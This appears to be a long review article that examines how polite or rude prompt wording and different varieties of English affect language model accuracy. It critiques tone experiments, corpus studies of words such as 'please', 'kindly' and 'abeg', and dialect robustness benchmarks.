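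Even the agreement may be overstated. The English form lists the sentences in the intended order and gives "12345678" as its sample answer, so a rater who copied the sample would appear to agree perfectly. The Japanese form has the same weakness, with "ABCDEFGH" as the sample.

Yin and colleagues describe the raters as native speakers but give neither their number nor their countries, so the raters could come from Leeds, Lagos or Singapore. If speakers from different places ranked the three "please" requests differently, the averages would bunch together as they do, and the levels would not measure the same thing for all speakers. Careless answers could have the same effect. Each rater's rankings and country could help separate these explanations, but Yin and colleagues published only averages.

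### What counts as neutral?

Dobariya and Kumar wrote several prefixes for each tone, so their results depend less on a single sentence. But formality tends to rise with politeness. Their very polite set includes "Can I request your assistance with this question" and the request with "kindly", both of which would suit an office letter. The very rude set includes "Hey gofer, figure this out", where "gofer" is originally American slang for someone who runs errands. A difference between these sets could therefore reflect register as much as courtesy.

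Tone and formality only partly match. "You poor creature", also in the very rude set, sounds old-fashioned rather than casual. "Try to focus and try to answer this question" counts as rude, though a patient teacher might say it to a child. Dobariya and Kumar report no human ratings of the prefixes, and they acknowledge that their markers of politeness may not account for cross-cultural differences.

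The word "kindly" seems unlikely to explain why very polite prompts scored 1.4 points below neutral ones in their first paper. It appears in one of the three very polite prefixes. If each prefix was used on a third of the questions, the word would have to lower scores on its third by about 4.2 points, which seems a large effect for one word. The difference also reversed when they reran the questions. Scoring each prefix separately would be an easy way to check.

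A more basic problem is that the neutral prompts are mildly polite by Dobariya and Kumar's own definition, which excludes polite wording such as "please". The neutral prompts have no added prefix, but every prompt in the experiment, whatever its tone, contains the instruction "Please answer this multiple-choice question". The very rude prompt therefore combines a courteous request with an insult. One of the polite prefixes, "Please answer the following question", repeats the request, so comparing it with the neutral prompt tests the effect of a second polite request.

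The neutral prompt also differs from the others in a way unrelated to tone, because it is the only one without a prefix sentence before the question. The random words that Shimgekar and colleagues added to their prompts often lowered accuracy on their own, so a fair baseline needs an added sentence with no particular tone. Comparisons between polite and rude prompts avoid this problem because both have a prefix.

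The other studies use different baselines. Yin and colleagues began with four levels, one of them neutral, but don't say which of the final eight is neutral. The bare command at level 4 seems the most likely, and English raters placed it slightly below the midpoint of the scale. *No Universal Courtesy* has no neutral category. Its plainest prompts are commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement", which it calls "bald-on-record", a term from politeness theory for a direct request with no softening.

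"More polite than neutral" can mean more polite than a bare command or than a prompt that already contains "please". Whether a bare command is neutral depends on the situation. "Answer the question" is normal on an exam paper but curt in an email to a colleague. Bare commands are close to the norm with chatbots, since *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* classified users as blunt in about four-fifths of conversations.

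### The English prompts in PLUM

*No Universal Courtesy* uses 100 different English prompts in each category, so an odd phrase in one prompt has little effect on the average. This is one clear advantage over the other two tone experiments. The researchers released the prompts in all three languages as a corpus called PLUM.

A language model drafted the prompts, and annotators with native or near-native proficiency in each language revised them. The annotators largely agreed on each prompt's category, with a mean Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.83 across the languages. The researchers give no separate figure for English.

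The researchers warn that the Hindi and Spanish prompts reflect the annotators' own dialects and don't systematically cover regional variation. They give no such warning about English, which they describe as a globally recognised "reference standard". But the English prompts have regional features too. They include the spellings "summarise" and "globalisation", and one asks for advice on writing a "CV", where an American would usually write "résumé". These conventions are common in Britain, India and much of the Commonwealth. The researchers work in New Delhi, but a language model wrote the first drafts, so the wording can't confidently be attributed to Indian English.

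"Kindly" appears in 8 of the 100 positive-politeness prompts and in none of the 20 negative-politeness prompts printed in the paper. It probably did not distort the comparison much. If the word lowered a score by 4 points on a 100-point scale, the difference of 8 percentage points in how often it appears would create a false effect of 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 points.

A bigger concern is whether the categories mean the same thing across varieties of English. In politeness theory, positive politeness emphasises friendliness and shared identity, while negative politeness relies on deference and indirectness. In PLUM, however, "If it's not too much trouble, could you" opens four of the positive-politeness prompts and one of the 20 printed negative-politeness prompts. The main example of positive politeness begins "Could you please help me understand", which is indirect as well as friendly. Annotators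 who follow the same guidelines can agree on a label even if speakers of other varieties would draw the line elsewhere, so a high kappa doesn't show whether the categories carry over.

### Paraphrases from language models

Broader studies of prompt sensitivity often reword the task itself instead of adding polite or rude words. Their conclusions depend on the new wording keeping the same meaning, and language models often generate that wording.

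Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index of how much rewording a prompt changes a model's behaviour. Take two versions of a prompt, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the response *y*₂ that the model gives to *x*₂. The index compares how likely the model is to produce that response after each version:

|log P(*y*₂ | *x*₁) − log P(*y*₂ | *x*₂)| / length of *y*₂ in tokens

It then averages this quantity over all pairs of versions, in both directions. A high value means that rewording makes the same response much more or less likely. But if a paraphrase asks for something different, a good model should respond differently, and the index would count that as sensitivity.

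Chatterjee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write 20 paraphrases of each prompt, and they report no human check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. One of their published examples turns "How much do you know about Buddhism?" into a yes-or-no question, "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" Others keep the request but change its register, replacing "Explain" with "Expound on" or with "Explicate", which few people would type into a chatbot.

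The study also tested spelling mistakes by inserting, dropping, swapping or replacing letters at random. It took these types of error from a 1993 British report on the spelling of 11- and 15-year-olds. Random errors are a reasonable imitation of careless typing but not of dialect spelling, which follows patterns.

These weaknesses matter most for open-ended tasks, where nearly every model was most sensitive to paraphrasing. On multiple-choice questions, models were most sensitive to the template, meaning details such as capital letters, colons and spacing. For the chat version of Llama-2-7b, the index on MMLU was 0.81 for changes of template and 0.14 for paraphrases. Switching from "Q:" to "QUESTION:" has very little to do with dialect, so the template result doesn't depend on whose English the paraphrases are in.

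Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked meaning more carefully in *ProSA*. For tests with definite answers, they wrote 12 prompts per dataset by hand, in four styles that included role play and emotional support. For two sets of open-ended requests, two versions of GPT-4 rewrote every prompt, and the researchers checked and refined the results. "Proficient English annotators" then compared a sample of 100 pairs from each set and judged that 88% to 92% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, depending on the set and the GPT-4 version. *ProSA* doesn't specify which variety of English the annotators spoke.

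The remaining 8% to 12% can't explain all the sensitivity they found. On the harder set, Arena Hard Auto, answer quality on a 0-to-1 scale differed by an average of about 0.25 between two versions of a prompt. The annotators' figures imply that 8% of one model's rewrites and 12% of the other's changed the meaning, so the two rewrites could differ in meaning in up to 20% of cases. The average over the three possible pairs is at most about 13%. Even if every such difference in meaning changed the quality score by the maximum of 1, it would account for only about 0.13 of the 0.25. On the easier set, the average differences were below 0.04, so changes in meaning could in principle account for all of them.

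Zhuo and colleagues present their prompts as reflecting how different people phrase the same request. GPT-4's rewrites represent those people's phrasing only to the extent that GPT-4 reproduces it. Someone who writes in Nigerian or Indian English may phrase a request in ways that neither GPT-4 nor the researchers would choose.

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which rewording changed a question's meaning. The researchers used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, to write nine versions of each of 11,469 factual questions. They removed invalid versions but report no human check of meaning. In the example, the original question is "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", and the expected answer is Khartoum. The new version replaces "At which city" with "At which geographical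 location". The model answered "Sudan's confluence", which counted as wrong even though the question no longer asked for a city.

In another example from the same study, the model was asked for the name of the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld* and replied "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which looks like a real failure. The dataset therefore mixes real sensitivity to wording with changed questions, in unknown proportions. Razavi and colleagues also found that models answered correctly more often when a version stayed close to the original wording, and they suggest that the models may have seen the original in training. But versions further from the original are also more likely to have changed the question.

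### Can a few words matter?

Tone experiments are based on the assumption that a few words in a short wrapper can affect the answer to a long exam question. If "Would you be so kind" can change a model's accuracy, an unusual verb form of the same length might too. The template results in Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that models react to even smaller changes, although that paper's index can rise while the model's answer stays the same.

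The wordings "kindly", "Giving the number" and "these question" could have changed scores in these experiments, but nobody has shown that any of them did.

The wording problems most weaken claims about fine degrees of politeness. Yin and colleagues concluded that the best level of politeness differs between languages, but their levels are not equally spaced. English raters hardly distinguished level 7 from level 6, whereas Japanese raters placed them a full step apart. Comparisons with Dobariya and Kumar's neutral prompt and estimates of sensitivity based on unchecked paraphrases are also weak.

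Other findings still hold, including Llama2-70B's sharp drop in performance at the rudest level and the effect of formatting on multiple-choice tests. Wording flaws also can't explain why the ranking of Dobariya and Kumar's tones changed between runs, provided that the prefixes stayed the same. None of these studies reports which variety of English its raters or annotators spoke, so it is unknown whether readers in Lagos or Delhi would rank the same prompts in the same order.

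## Do politeness words carry the same weight in different Englishes?

British and American readers mostly agree about when "please" is polite, although they use it at different rates and for partly different purposes. "Kindly" differs more between countries. Kenyan students use it when writing to lecturers whose help they need, but in British spoken requests it is very rare and sometimes sarcastic. There is less evidence for other words and countries, because few linguists have counted the same expressions in the same kinds of text.

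Variational pragmatics studies such differences. Pragmatics is the study of how people use language in context, for instance to ask, thank or refuse. In *Variational Pragmatics*, Schneider (2021) defines the field as the systematic study of conventions of use across national, regional and social varieties of the same language. The definition covers only varieties that people speak natively, so it fits poorly in countries such as Nigeria, where most people learn English as a second language.

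### Two kinds of corpus

Much of the evidence comes from corpora, searchable collections of real writing or transcribed speech. The International Corpus of English (ICE) is a set of matched corpora from different countries. Each has about a million words, typically 600,000 from speech and 400,000 from writing (Davies and Fuchs, 2015, *Expanding horizons in the study of World Englishes*). The compilers follow a shared list of text types, including private conversations, business letters and exam scripts, and take care that all the speakers come from the right country. A researcher can therefore compare Indian business letters with British ones, which keeps register roughly constant.

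ICE covered 13 varieties in 2015 and has grown since. Unuabonah (2026), for example, used its components from Ghana and Uganda in *Commentary pragmatic markers in Ghanaian and Ugandan Englishes*. The main weakness of ICE is its size, since each component's million words contain few examples of any one polite expression. Murphy (2025) notes in *Separated by a common im/politeness marker* that the British component has only 88 instances of "please" in its 600,000 words of speech.

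The Corpus of Global Web-based English (GloWbE) is far larger, with 1.9 billion words from 1.8 million web pages in 20 countries. To get a nearly random set of pages, Davies and Fuchs searched Google for hundreds of very common three-word strings, such as "and from the", one country at a time. Half of the two million addresses they collected came from searches of blogs only. About a fifth of the rest were also blogs, so blogs make up about 60% of the total. Anyone can use the corpus to look up how often a word occurs in each country.

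Google works out a site's country from its domain name or, for addresses such as .com, from its server, its visitors and the sites that link to it. Davies and Fuchs checked hundreds of sites and found none in the wrong country. But people from anywhere can comment on a British site. Murphy estimated from American spellings such as "color" that 10% to 15% of the writers in the British and American parts of the corpus are from elsewhere. This mixing would make British and American usage look more alike than they are.

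### Country or register?

Blogs make up about 60% of GloWbE's material from each country, but the corpus design doesn't control what kinds of blogs they are or what makes up the other 40%. The published totals suggest that the American and British parts differ. They have almost the same number of words, but the American part has 275,156 pages and the British part 381,841, so the average American page is nearly 40% longer, at about 1,400 words compared with 1,000. The American pages could have longer articles or longer comment threads, and people probably use "please" differently in articles and comments.

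Dunn (2021), in *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, considered whether register could explain apparent differences between countries. Dunn trained a classifier to identify which country 1,000-word samples came from by their grammatical constructions. For English web pages from 14 countries, the best version scored 0.96 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But if the Australian samples were mostly newspaper articles and the New Zealand samples mostly forum posts, the classifier could get the country right just by recognising the register.

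Dunn judged this confound "not likely", citing the size of the datasets, the consistent collection method, repeated tests on held-out samples, the number of countries, and a comparison of web pages with Twitter. More data doesn't remove a systematic imbalance, and held-out samples from the same corpus would share it. The comparison with Twitter is more persuasive, because a national pattern that appears in both tweets and web pages is harder to attribute to the mix of websites.

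Dunn left open whether regional and register variation are the same kind of phenomenon. Answering that would require texts labelled for both place and register.

Even if register has little effect on Dunn's results for grammar, it affects how people use "please". In samples from GloWbE, Murphy found that about 88% of uses were in imperatives, such as "Please click here", and about 6% in questions. In a set of workplace emails, more than a third were in questions. Murphy attributes the difference to audience, since websites address an unknown public while an email goes to someone the writer knows. "Please come to my office" could sound threatening from a boss, so "Could you please come to my office?" is gentler.

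### "Please" in Britain and the United States

Those emails come from Murphy and De Felice's *Routine politeness in American and British English requests* (2019). Murphy and De Felice extracted 675 requests from a corpus of British workplace emails and 675 from a comparable American one. Both corpora had labels for every request, however it was phrased, so Murphy and De Felice could count requests with and without "please".

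The British requests included "please" about twice as often as the American ones. It was nearly mandatory in British imperatives and half as common in American imperatives. Much of the difference came from set phrases that require little or nothing of the reader, such as "Please find attached", which occurred 20 times in the British emails and twice in the American emails. Murphy and De Felice concluded that "please" marks conventional politeness in British English but an unequal relationship in American English.

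A British reader may hardly notice "please" in a small request, while an American reader may wonder why it is there. Murphy describes an American study in which "please" was counterproductive when people asked a stranger for a small favour, apparently because it sounded too formal or like pleading. It was much more effective in a companion study with higher stakes. The reaction to "please" in small requests might help explain why the American raters in Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues' study judged requests that open with "please" slightly impolite.

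Counting uses of "please" instead of requests gives a different result. The word occurs more than 90,000 times in each of the American and British parts of GloWbE, and the British total is only 1.5% higher. To find out how people used it, Murphy and student assistants classified 800 examples from each country.

The most common use of "please" in both samples was in requests that benefit the writer, which made up 44.9% of the American examples and 40.4% of the British ones. British writers used "please" more in routine instructions and in phrases such as "please note", while Americans used it more in arguments. Sarcastic or hostile demands, such as telling opponents to educate themselves, were a third more common in the American sample, and dismissals such as "Oh please" were more than twice as common. About 70% of the American examples and 58% of the British ones were in categories that could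 easily impose on or offend the reader.

Sarcasm can't fully explain why the twofold difference in the emails disappeared on the web. The totals are almost equal and requests make up a slightly larger share of the American sample, so American pages seem to have at least as many sincere requests with "please" as British pages do. American pages may contain more requests overall, or Americans may use "please" more readily on websites than in office email. Searching for "please" can't distinguish these explanations, because it misses every request without the word.

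Murphy also asked people how polite the examples sounded. In an online survey, 1,325 American and 1,293 British adults each rated 12 excerpts from a set of 78, on a scale from 1 ("definitely polite") to 5 ("definitely not polite"). Requests averaged 2.02, hostile demands 3.70 and dismissals 3.84. Respondents from both countries agreed on which uses were polite, and Murphy concludes that there is little potential for misunderstanding.

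This is good evidence that "please" does not mean something fundamentally different in the two countries. It is less informative about the small changes in wording used in a tone experiment, because the survey was designed to check whether readers could tell sincere requests from hostile ones. That difference is much larger than the one between "Please answer" and "Could you please answer". The survey also did not compare the same request with and without "please".

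*The magic word?* (Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers, 2024) found "please" in only 7% of request attempts in everyday conversation. People typically used it when the other person had already shown unwillingness or was busy with something incompatible with the request, so including it can be a sign that the speaker expects resistance. The striking contrast with British office emails can't be attributed to nationality, because talking to someone in the same room is also a different register from writing to a colleague.

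### "Kindly" and "please" in Kenya

The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* describes "kindly" in requests as old-fashioned and formal. Buregeya and Otiso (2025), in *Kindly as a polite request mitigator and more in Kenyan English usage*, argue that it is neither in Kenya. They collected 105 texts, WhatsApp messages and emails that students, colleagues and acquaintances had sent them between 2015 and 2023. All the messages contain "kindly", so the sample can show how Kenyans use the word but not how often.

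Buregeya and Otiso cite earlier counts of "kindly" and "please" in requests. In the written Kenyan texts in ICE, "kindly" introduces a polite imperative 9 times and "please" 20 times. In another set of Kenyan requests, "kindly" plus an imperative accounted for 16% and "please" plus an imperative for 18%. For Britain, they cite the linguist Geoffrey Leech, who found only four requests with "kindly" in ten million words of speech, two of which were the same sarcastic sentence, "Will you kindly shut up!"

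If the Kenyan texts total the standard 400,000 words, 9 uses of "kindly" is about 22 per million words, compared with 0.4 per million in British speech. This ratio mixes country with register, because the Kenyan figure is for writing, and a formal word should be more common in writing anywhere. A count from British letters would be a fairer comparison. The Kenyan texts are also about three decades old. Buregeya and Otiso suspect that "kindly" has since gained ground on "please", although they can't confirm this from their own messages.

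Their evidence about function is stronger. *Collins English Dictionary* says that a person who asks someone to "kindly" do something is showing authority or anger. In the Kenyan messages, students often use the word when writing to lecturers, who have authority over them. One student wrote "Kindly please help me am stranded". Another asked for a missing exam link with "humbly", "kindly" and "please" in the same sentence. These students had good reason to be polite, and it is hard to believe they meant to sound bossy or sarcastic.

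Kenyans also use "kindly" where British or American readers would not expect it, as in "My apologies kindly" or "Kindly, I will do so tomorrow". Neither sentence contains a request to soften. Buregeya and Otiso suggest that in such cases the word simply maintains good relations, much as a greeting does. They also give 18 examples of "kindly" and "please" side by side. They quote a former technical editor who warned that using both in one sentence would seem "smarmy or ingratiating", and reply that the Kenyan writers didn't mean it that way.

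Buregeya and Otiso did not ask recipients to rate the messages, so we can't tell whether Kenyans find "kindly" more polite than "please", equally polite or merely routine. The counts also cover only Kenya and Britain. Navneet and colleagues associate "kindly" with Indian professional writing, but these counts don't show how common it is in India or how Indian readers interpret it. GloWbE, which has about 96 million words from India and 43 million from Nigeria, could supply counts for both countries if someone removed the cases where "kindly" means "in a kind way".

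The weight of "please" may also differ between Englishes. *Please-requests in Cameroonian and Kenyan private (social) letters* (2008) examined 300 letters from 1990 to 1996. The writers often surrounded "please" with other softening phrases, and sometimes used it where politeness was not obviously the purpose. The article describes this as "over-use", more so in Cameroon than in Kenya, but the term makes sense only relative to some other norm. To the correspondents, this amount of "please" may have been ordinary, and a shorter request might have seemed abrupt.

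### "Abeg" in Nigeria

Nigerian English has a polite word of its own, "abeg", which comes from "I beg" by way of Nigerian Pidgin. Dictionaries could reasonably translate it as "please". Unuabonah, Oyebola and Gut (2021), in *Abeg na! we write so our comments can be posted!*, searched for it in the Nigerian parts of ICE and GloWbE. They discarded sentences that were entirely in Pidgin because they were studying the word's use in Nigerian English.

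Unuabonah and colleagues found 4 instances in ICE and 711 in GloWbE. All 4 ICE instances came from private conversations, although ICE also includes business letters, exam scripts and other text types. The rate in those conversations was 2.2 per 100,000 words, which they consider similar to the 1.7 in GloWbE. With only 4 instances, however, the true rate in conversation could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 5.7.

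Several of the article's web examples address "Linda", who runs a blog, and one asks her to "post my comment". Much of the GloWbE count may therefore come from the comment sections of popular blogs, where people write informally and argue.

In these comments, "abeg" can soften a request, but it can also add force to an order, a complaint or an opinion. One writer uses it to tell people to stop attacking another commenter, and another uses it to tell someone to go away or be quiet. "Please" can also be sincere or impatient. Unuabonah and colleagues give no figures for how often "abeg" softens and how often it emphasises.

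An experimenter making a Nigerian version of a polite prompt might replace "Please answer this question" with "Abeg answer this question". This would change the dialect but also make the register more casual, and some readers might find the new prompt impatient. A more formal Nigerian request would match the original better, though someone would need to check that Nigerian readers find it equally polite.

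### Is an indirect request more polite?

Politeness doesn't depend only on particular words, so linguists also compare how directly people ask. A widely used nine-step scale, set out in *(In)directness of Requesting in Hindi*, runs from imperatives such as "Be quiet" to hints, with questions such as "Could you be quiet?" just before the hints. An influential early theory held that requests become more polite as they become less direct, but Stadler (2025) points out in *Conventionalization, expectation, politeness and pragmatic impact* that this doesn't hold in all cultures.

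For *Asking politely?*, a set of conference slides from 2018, Kranich and Bruns asked 232 speakers of American English, British English, Indian English and German to write what someone would say in eight situations. In one, a boss wants the workers in a noisy office to be quiet. A British participant wrote "Could you keep the noise down a bit, please?" and an Indian participant wrote "Hey guys it's feels like I'm in fish market". The Indian answer counts as less direct because it is a hint, but it is hardly more polite.

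Kranich and Bruns report only one significant difference in directness, between older and younger German speakers. Indian and British speakers may still differ, because dividing the participants by age as well as language left an average of 29 people per group, and a test that small could miss a moderate difference. Kranich and Bruns also note that some features of the Indian answers might reflect second-language proficiency, and they left Indian English out of their plans for the main project because it is a second-language variety.

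This kind of questionnaire puts everyone in the same situation, but people may not write what they would actually say. Degenhardt (2021), in *Requests in Indian and Sri Lankan English*, notes that most research on requests in World Englishes has relied on questionnaires and role plays, and that South Asian varieties have received little research of any kind. Degenhardt instead compared requests in the spoken parts of ICE from India, Sri Lanka and Britain. Recorded speech is more natural, but the situations no longer match exactly.

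For *Expressing gratitude in Nigerian English* (2024), Gut and Unuabonah used both methods, analysing more than 1,300 expressions of thanks from questionnaires and 628 from ICE. They found distinctive Nigerian ways of thanking people that reflect local customs. *Patterns of thanking in Asian Englishes* (2026) compared the ICE components from Hong Kong, Singapore, India and Britain, and found influence from both local norms and the conventions of English elsewhere. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "Asian English" as having one style of politeness.

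Outsiders may also misjudge a variety as a whole. Lai and Tan (2023), in *Singlish particles and politeness work in face-threatening speech acts*, describe a common perception that Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, is impolite. Some people blame its particles, short words such as "lah" that speakers add to a sentence. This reputation is poor evidence of how Singaporeans hear one another, but raters in an experiment who share the prejudice might label a friendly Singlish prompt as rude.

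### How the ranking changes the result

These differences could change the conclusion of a tone experiment even if every score stayed the same. Suppose a model answers exam questions after three different prompt wrappers, and two readers rank the wrappers from 1 (least polite) to 3 (most polite). Reader A considers "kindly" especially courteous, while Reader B associates it with angry officials.

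| Wrapper | Model's accuracy | Reader A's rank | Reader B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer this question." | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| "Please answer this question." | 81% | 2 | 3 |
| "Kindly answer this question." | 79% | 3 | 1 |

Accuracy rises steadily with politeness if reader B ranks the prompts, from 79% to 80% to 81%. If reader A ranks them, it rises from 80% to 81% and then falls to 79% for the most polite prompt. An experimenter who relied on reader B would report that politeness helps, while one who relied on reader A would find no steady trend and might warn against too much politeness.

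The scores and rankings here are invented. Murphy's survey makes such a reversal unlikely for clearly sincere and clearly hostile uses of "please" in Britain and the United States. A reversal is more plausible for "kindly" in Kenya and Britain, because people in the two countries use it so differently, but usage is only indirect evidence of how readers would rank it. The question matters in practice because some tone experiments have included both words in their polite prompts.

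None of this research tested language models. Researchers can use corpora and surveys to help decide whether "polite" is the right label for a prompt, and for whom, but not to predict how the prompt will affect a model's accuracy. A model trained on text from many countries may have learned several uses of "kindly", and might respond to how formal or unusual the word is rather than to how polite it is.

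## How much worse do models do on other varieties of English?

Language models usually answer less accurately when a question is in a variety other than Standard English. For African American English alone, published estimates of the gap range from about zero to 14 percentage points. Much of that range seems to come from how researchers produce the non-standard text. Some hire speakers to write it, while others use grammatical rules or another language model. The size of the gap matters for tone experiments because it limits how large a false tone effect can be.

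### Questions that speakers rewrote

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning tasks, each written in both Standard and African American English. The team hired 13 self-identified speakers of African American English to rewrite questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning from seven existing benchmarks, leaving numbers, names and code unchanged. Other speakers checked that the rewritten questions sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing. GPT-4o flagged doubtful cases for another check.

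All 13 models scored lower on the African American English versions, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Among the stronger models, o1-preview fell from 89.2% to 86.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 81.0%, and GPT-4o from 83.2% to 71.6%.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's large fall comes from 240 planning questions. Each lists the steps of a task and which steps must come before others, then asks for the shortest possible time to finish. GPT-4o scored 78.3% on these in Standard English and 31.2% in African American English. On the other 976 questions, its accuracy fell by only about 3 points. When the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, the gap on the planning questions shrank from 47 points to 10. GPT-4o may have tended to answer without working through the question when the prompt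 was casual, which would be a different problem from failing to understand the dialect.

The rewritten prompts are more casual than the originals. One original begins "Given a mathematics problem, determine the answer." Its rewrite begins "Bet, so here's whatsup. Youn finna get a math problem". The original reads like an exam paper and the rewrite like a friend talking, so the two differ in register as well as dialect. Lin and colleagues asked for prompts that would sound natural, and natural speech is less formal than the original prompts. The casual wording makes the test more realistic, but it also makes it harder to attribute the gap to dialect alone.

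At least one rewrite also seems to have changed the question. In it, someone sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". This apparently meant that he sold 15 boxes on Sunday. GPT-4o took it to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which is a fair reading, but Lin and colleagues cite its answer as a reasoning failure.

The gap doesn't seem to be due only to the text being unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues added errors to the Standard English questions until they were as hard for three models to predict as the African American English ones. The two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on African American English than on the questions with added errors. Asking models to rewrite the question in Standard English before answering generally helped, but it didn't bring their scores up to the level they reached on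 the original Standard English questions.

### Native and non-native writers

For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English. Each writer saw a task and the desired output, then wrote the missing part of the prompt rather than translating a finished one. The study used about 100 examples from each of ten datasets, with an average of nearly 13 different prompts per example.

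The gaps were small. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o scored 94% with prompts from native speakers and 93% with prompts from non-native speakers. Reusens and colleagues also compared "Western" native speakers, who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States, with everyone else. GPT-4o scored 95% for the Western group and 93% for the others. None of the other four models (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B) had a gap of more than about one percentage point in either comparison.

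Most of the writers rated their own English as C1 or C2, the two highest levels of the European scale, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. It also doesn't show a consistent advantage for native speakers. The models were better at inferring the intended star rating of a food review when a non-native speaker had written it. GPT-4o scored 84% on these reviews and 77% on those by native speakers, which it often took to be more positive than the writer intended. On tasks that required longer text, the group with the advantage varied by dataset.

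Telling the model whether the writer was a native speaker had a much larger effect. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was 88% when the system prompt correctly described the writer as a native speaker and 63% when it correctly described the writer as non-native. The prompts themselves explained little of this gap, because accuracy on native speakers' prompts was also 63% when the researchers labelled them as non-native. Sonnet had started answering some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. The labels had little effect on GPT-4o.

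### Ratings instead of scores

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covered more varieties but did not measure accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan, Jamaican and Singaporean English, and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. Compared with its replies to standard American and British messages, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties were rated 9% worse for comprehension, 15% more condescending and 25% more demeaning, but also about 10% more respectful.

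The messages differed in genre as well as dialect. The Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan ones were letters to friends and family, the American and British ones were Reddit posts, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. A stranger's reply to a personal letter may well seem more condescending than a reply to a Reddit post about a city. Each group of raters also judged only its own variety, so the groups may have used the scale differently. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the sources varied in formality. Their results are good evidence that some speakers found the replies demeaning, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference between groups comes from dialect.

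The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The newest large commercial models in the studies below are o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and since superseded. Researchers tested those two only on machine-generated dialect.

### Grammar by rule

Paying speakers to rewrite tens of thousands of questions is expensive, so larger tests use software to rewrite them. The usual starting point is the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which 84 linguists recorded how widespread 235 grammatical features are in 77 varieties. These features include leaving out "is" before a noun phrase and using "it" where Standard English has "there".

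Multi-VALUE, a software package by Ziems and colleagues, applies these features as rewriting rules. Wherever a rule could apply in a sentence, the package applies it with a probability that reflects how common the feature is in the chosen dialect. One rule of African American English turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying", and the full set turns it into "She always be studying". Speakers of several dialects, including African American and Indian English, checked samples of the output.

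The atlas describes spontaneous speech, and people who drop "is" in conversation may not do so when typing an exam question. Multi-VALUE also raises the probability of rare features to stress-test models, so its output can contain unusually many of them.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert three sets of questions into six dialects, leaving the answer options and supporting text unchanged. Some small edits changed a model's answer. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" to "can you drive with a beer in texas" but "yes" when "you" became "y'all".

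On MMLU, GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.8 points. Pan and colleagues give more emphasis to its accuracy on only the questions it had answered correctly in Standard English. The table gives both measures.

| Variety | Accuracy on all questions | Change | Accuracy on questions correct in Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71.5% | | 100% |
| Chicano English | 70.8% | −0.7 | 97.4% |
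| Appalachian English | 70.5% | −1.0 | 94.9% |
| Southern English | 70.2% | −1.3 | 92.7% |
| African American English | 69.7% | −1.8 | 92.6% |
| Indian English | 68.9% | −2.6 | 90.9% |
| Singaporean English | 68.7% | −2.8 | 88.8% |

### A baseline that can only fall

The Standard English score in the last column is 100% because Pan and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got right in Standard English. Any change to the wording can lower this score but not raise it, whether or not the change has anything to do with dialect.

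The last column counts the correct answers a model lost but not the ones it gained. For Southern English, the fall to 92.7% means that GPT-4o mini lost about 610 of its 8,344 correct answers. But its overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, or about 150 questions, so it must have gained about 460 correct answers on questions it had previously got wrong.

In general, let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right in Standard English, *l* the share of those that it loses after rewording, and *g* the share of its wrong answers that become right. The overall change in accuracy is

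(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *l*

For Southern English, this is 0.285 × 13.8 − 0.715 × 7.3, or about −1.3 points. The restricted score includes only *l*, which can't be negative. A model whose answers often change when a question is reworded will have a high *l* even if the new wording is no harder.

Gemma 2B, the smallest model in the study, shows how misleading this can be. It scored 34.1% on MMLU in both Standard English and Singaporean English, but its accuracy on the restricted set fell by 21.5 points. With four options per question, 34.1% isn't far above guessing, and a model that is often guessing will change many of its answers whenever the wording changes.

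Pan and colleagues chose the restricted set because a person receives worse service when a model can answer their question in Standard English but not in their dialect. However, other users of the same dialect gain answers that they wouldn't have received in Standard English. To show that speakers of a dialect are worse off overall, a study has to count both the lost and the gained answers.

The missing control is a Standard English paraphrase of each question, with about as many small edits as the dialect version. An experimenter could then see how many correct answers the model loses after paraphrasing alone. If it lost 5% after paraphrasing and 7.3% after conversion to Southern English, dialect would account for only 2.3 points of the fall. If it lost 7.3% both times, the restricted score would give no evidence of a dialect effect. Losses from paraphrasing alone are plausible, since Yang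 and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing changes some answers, though not always from right to wrong.

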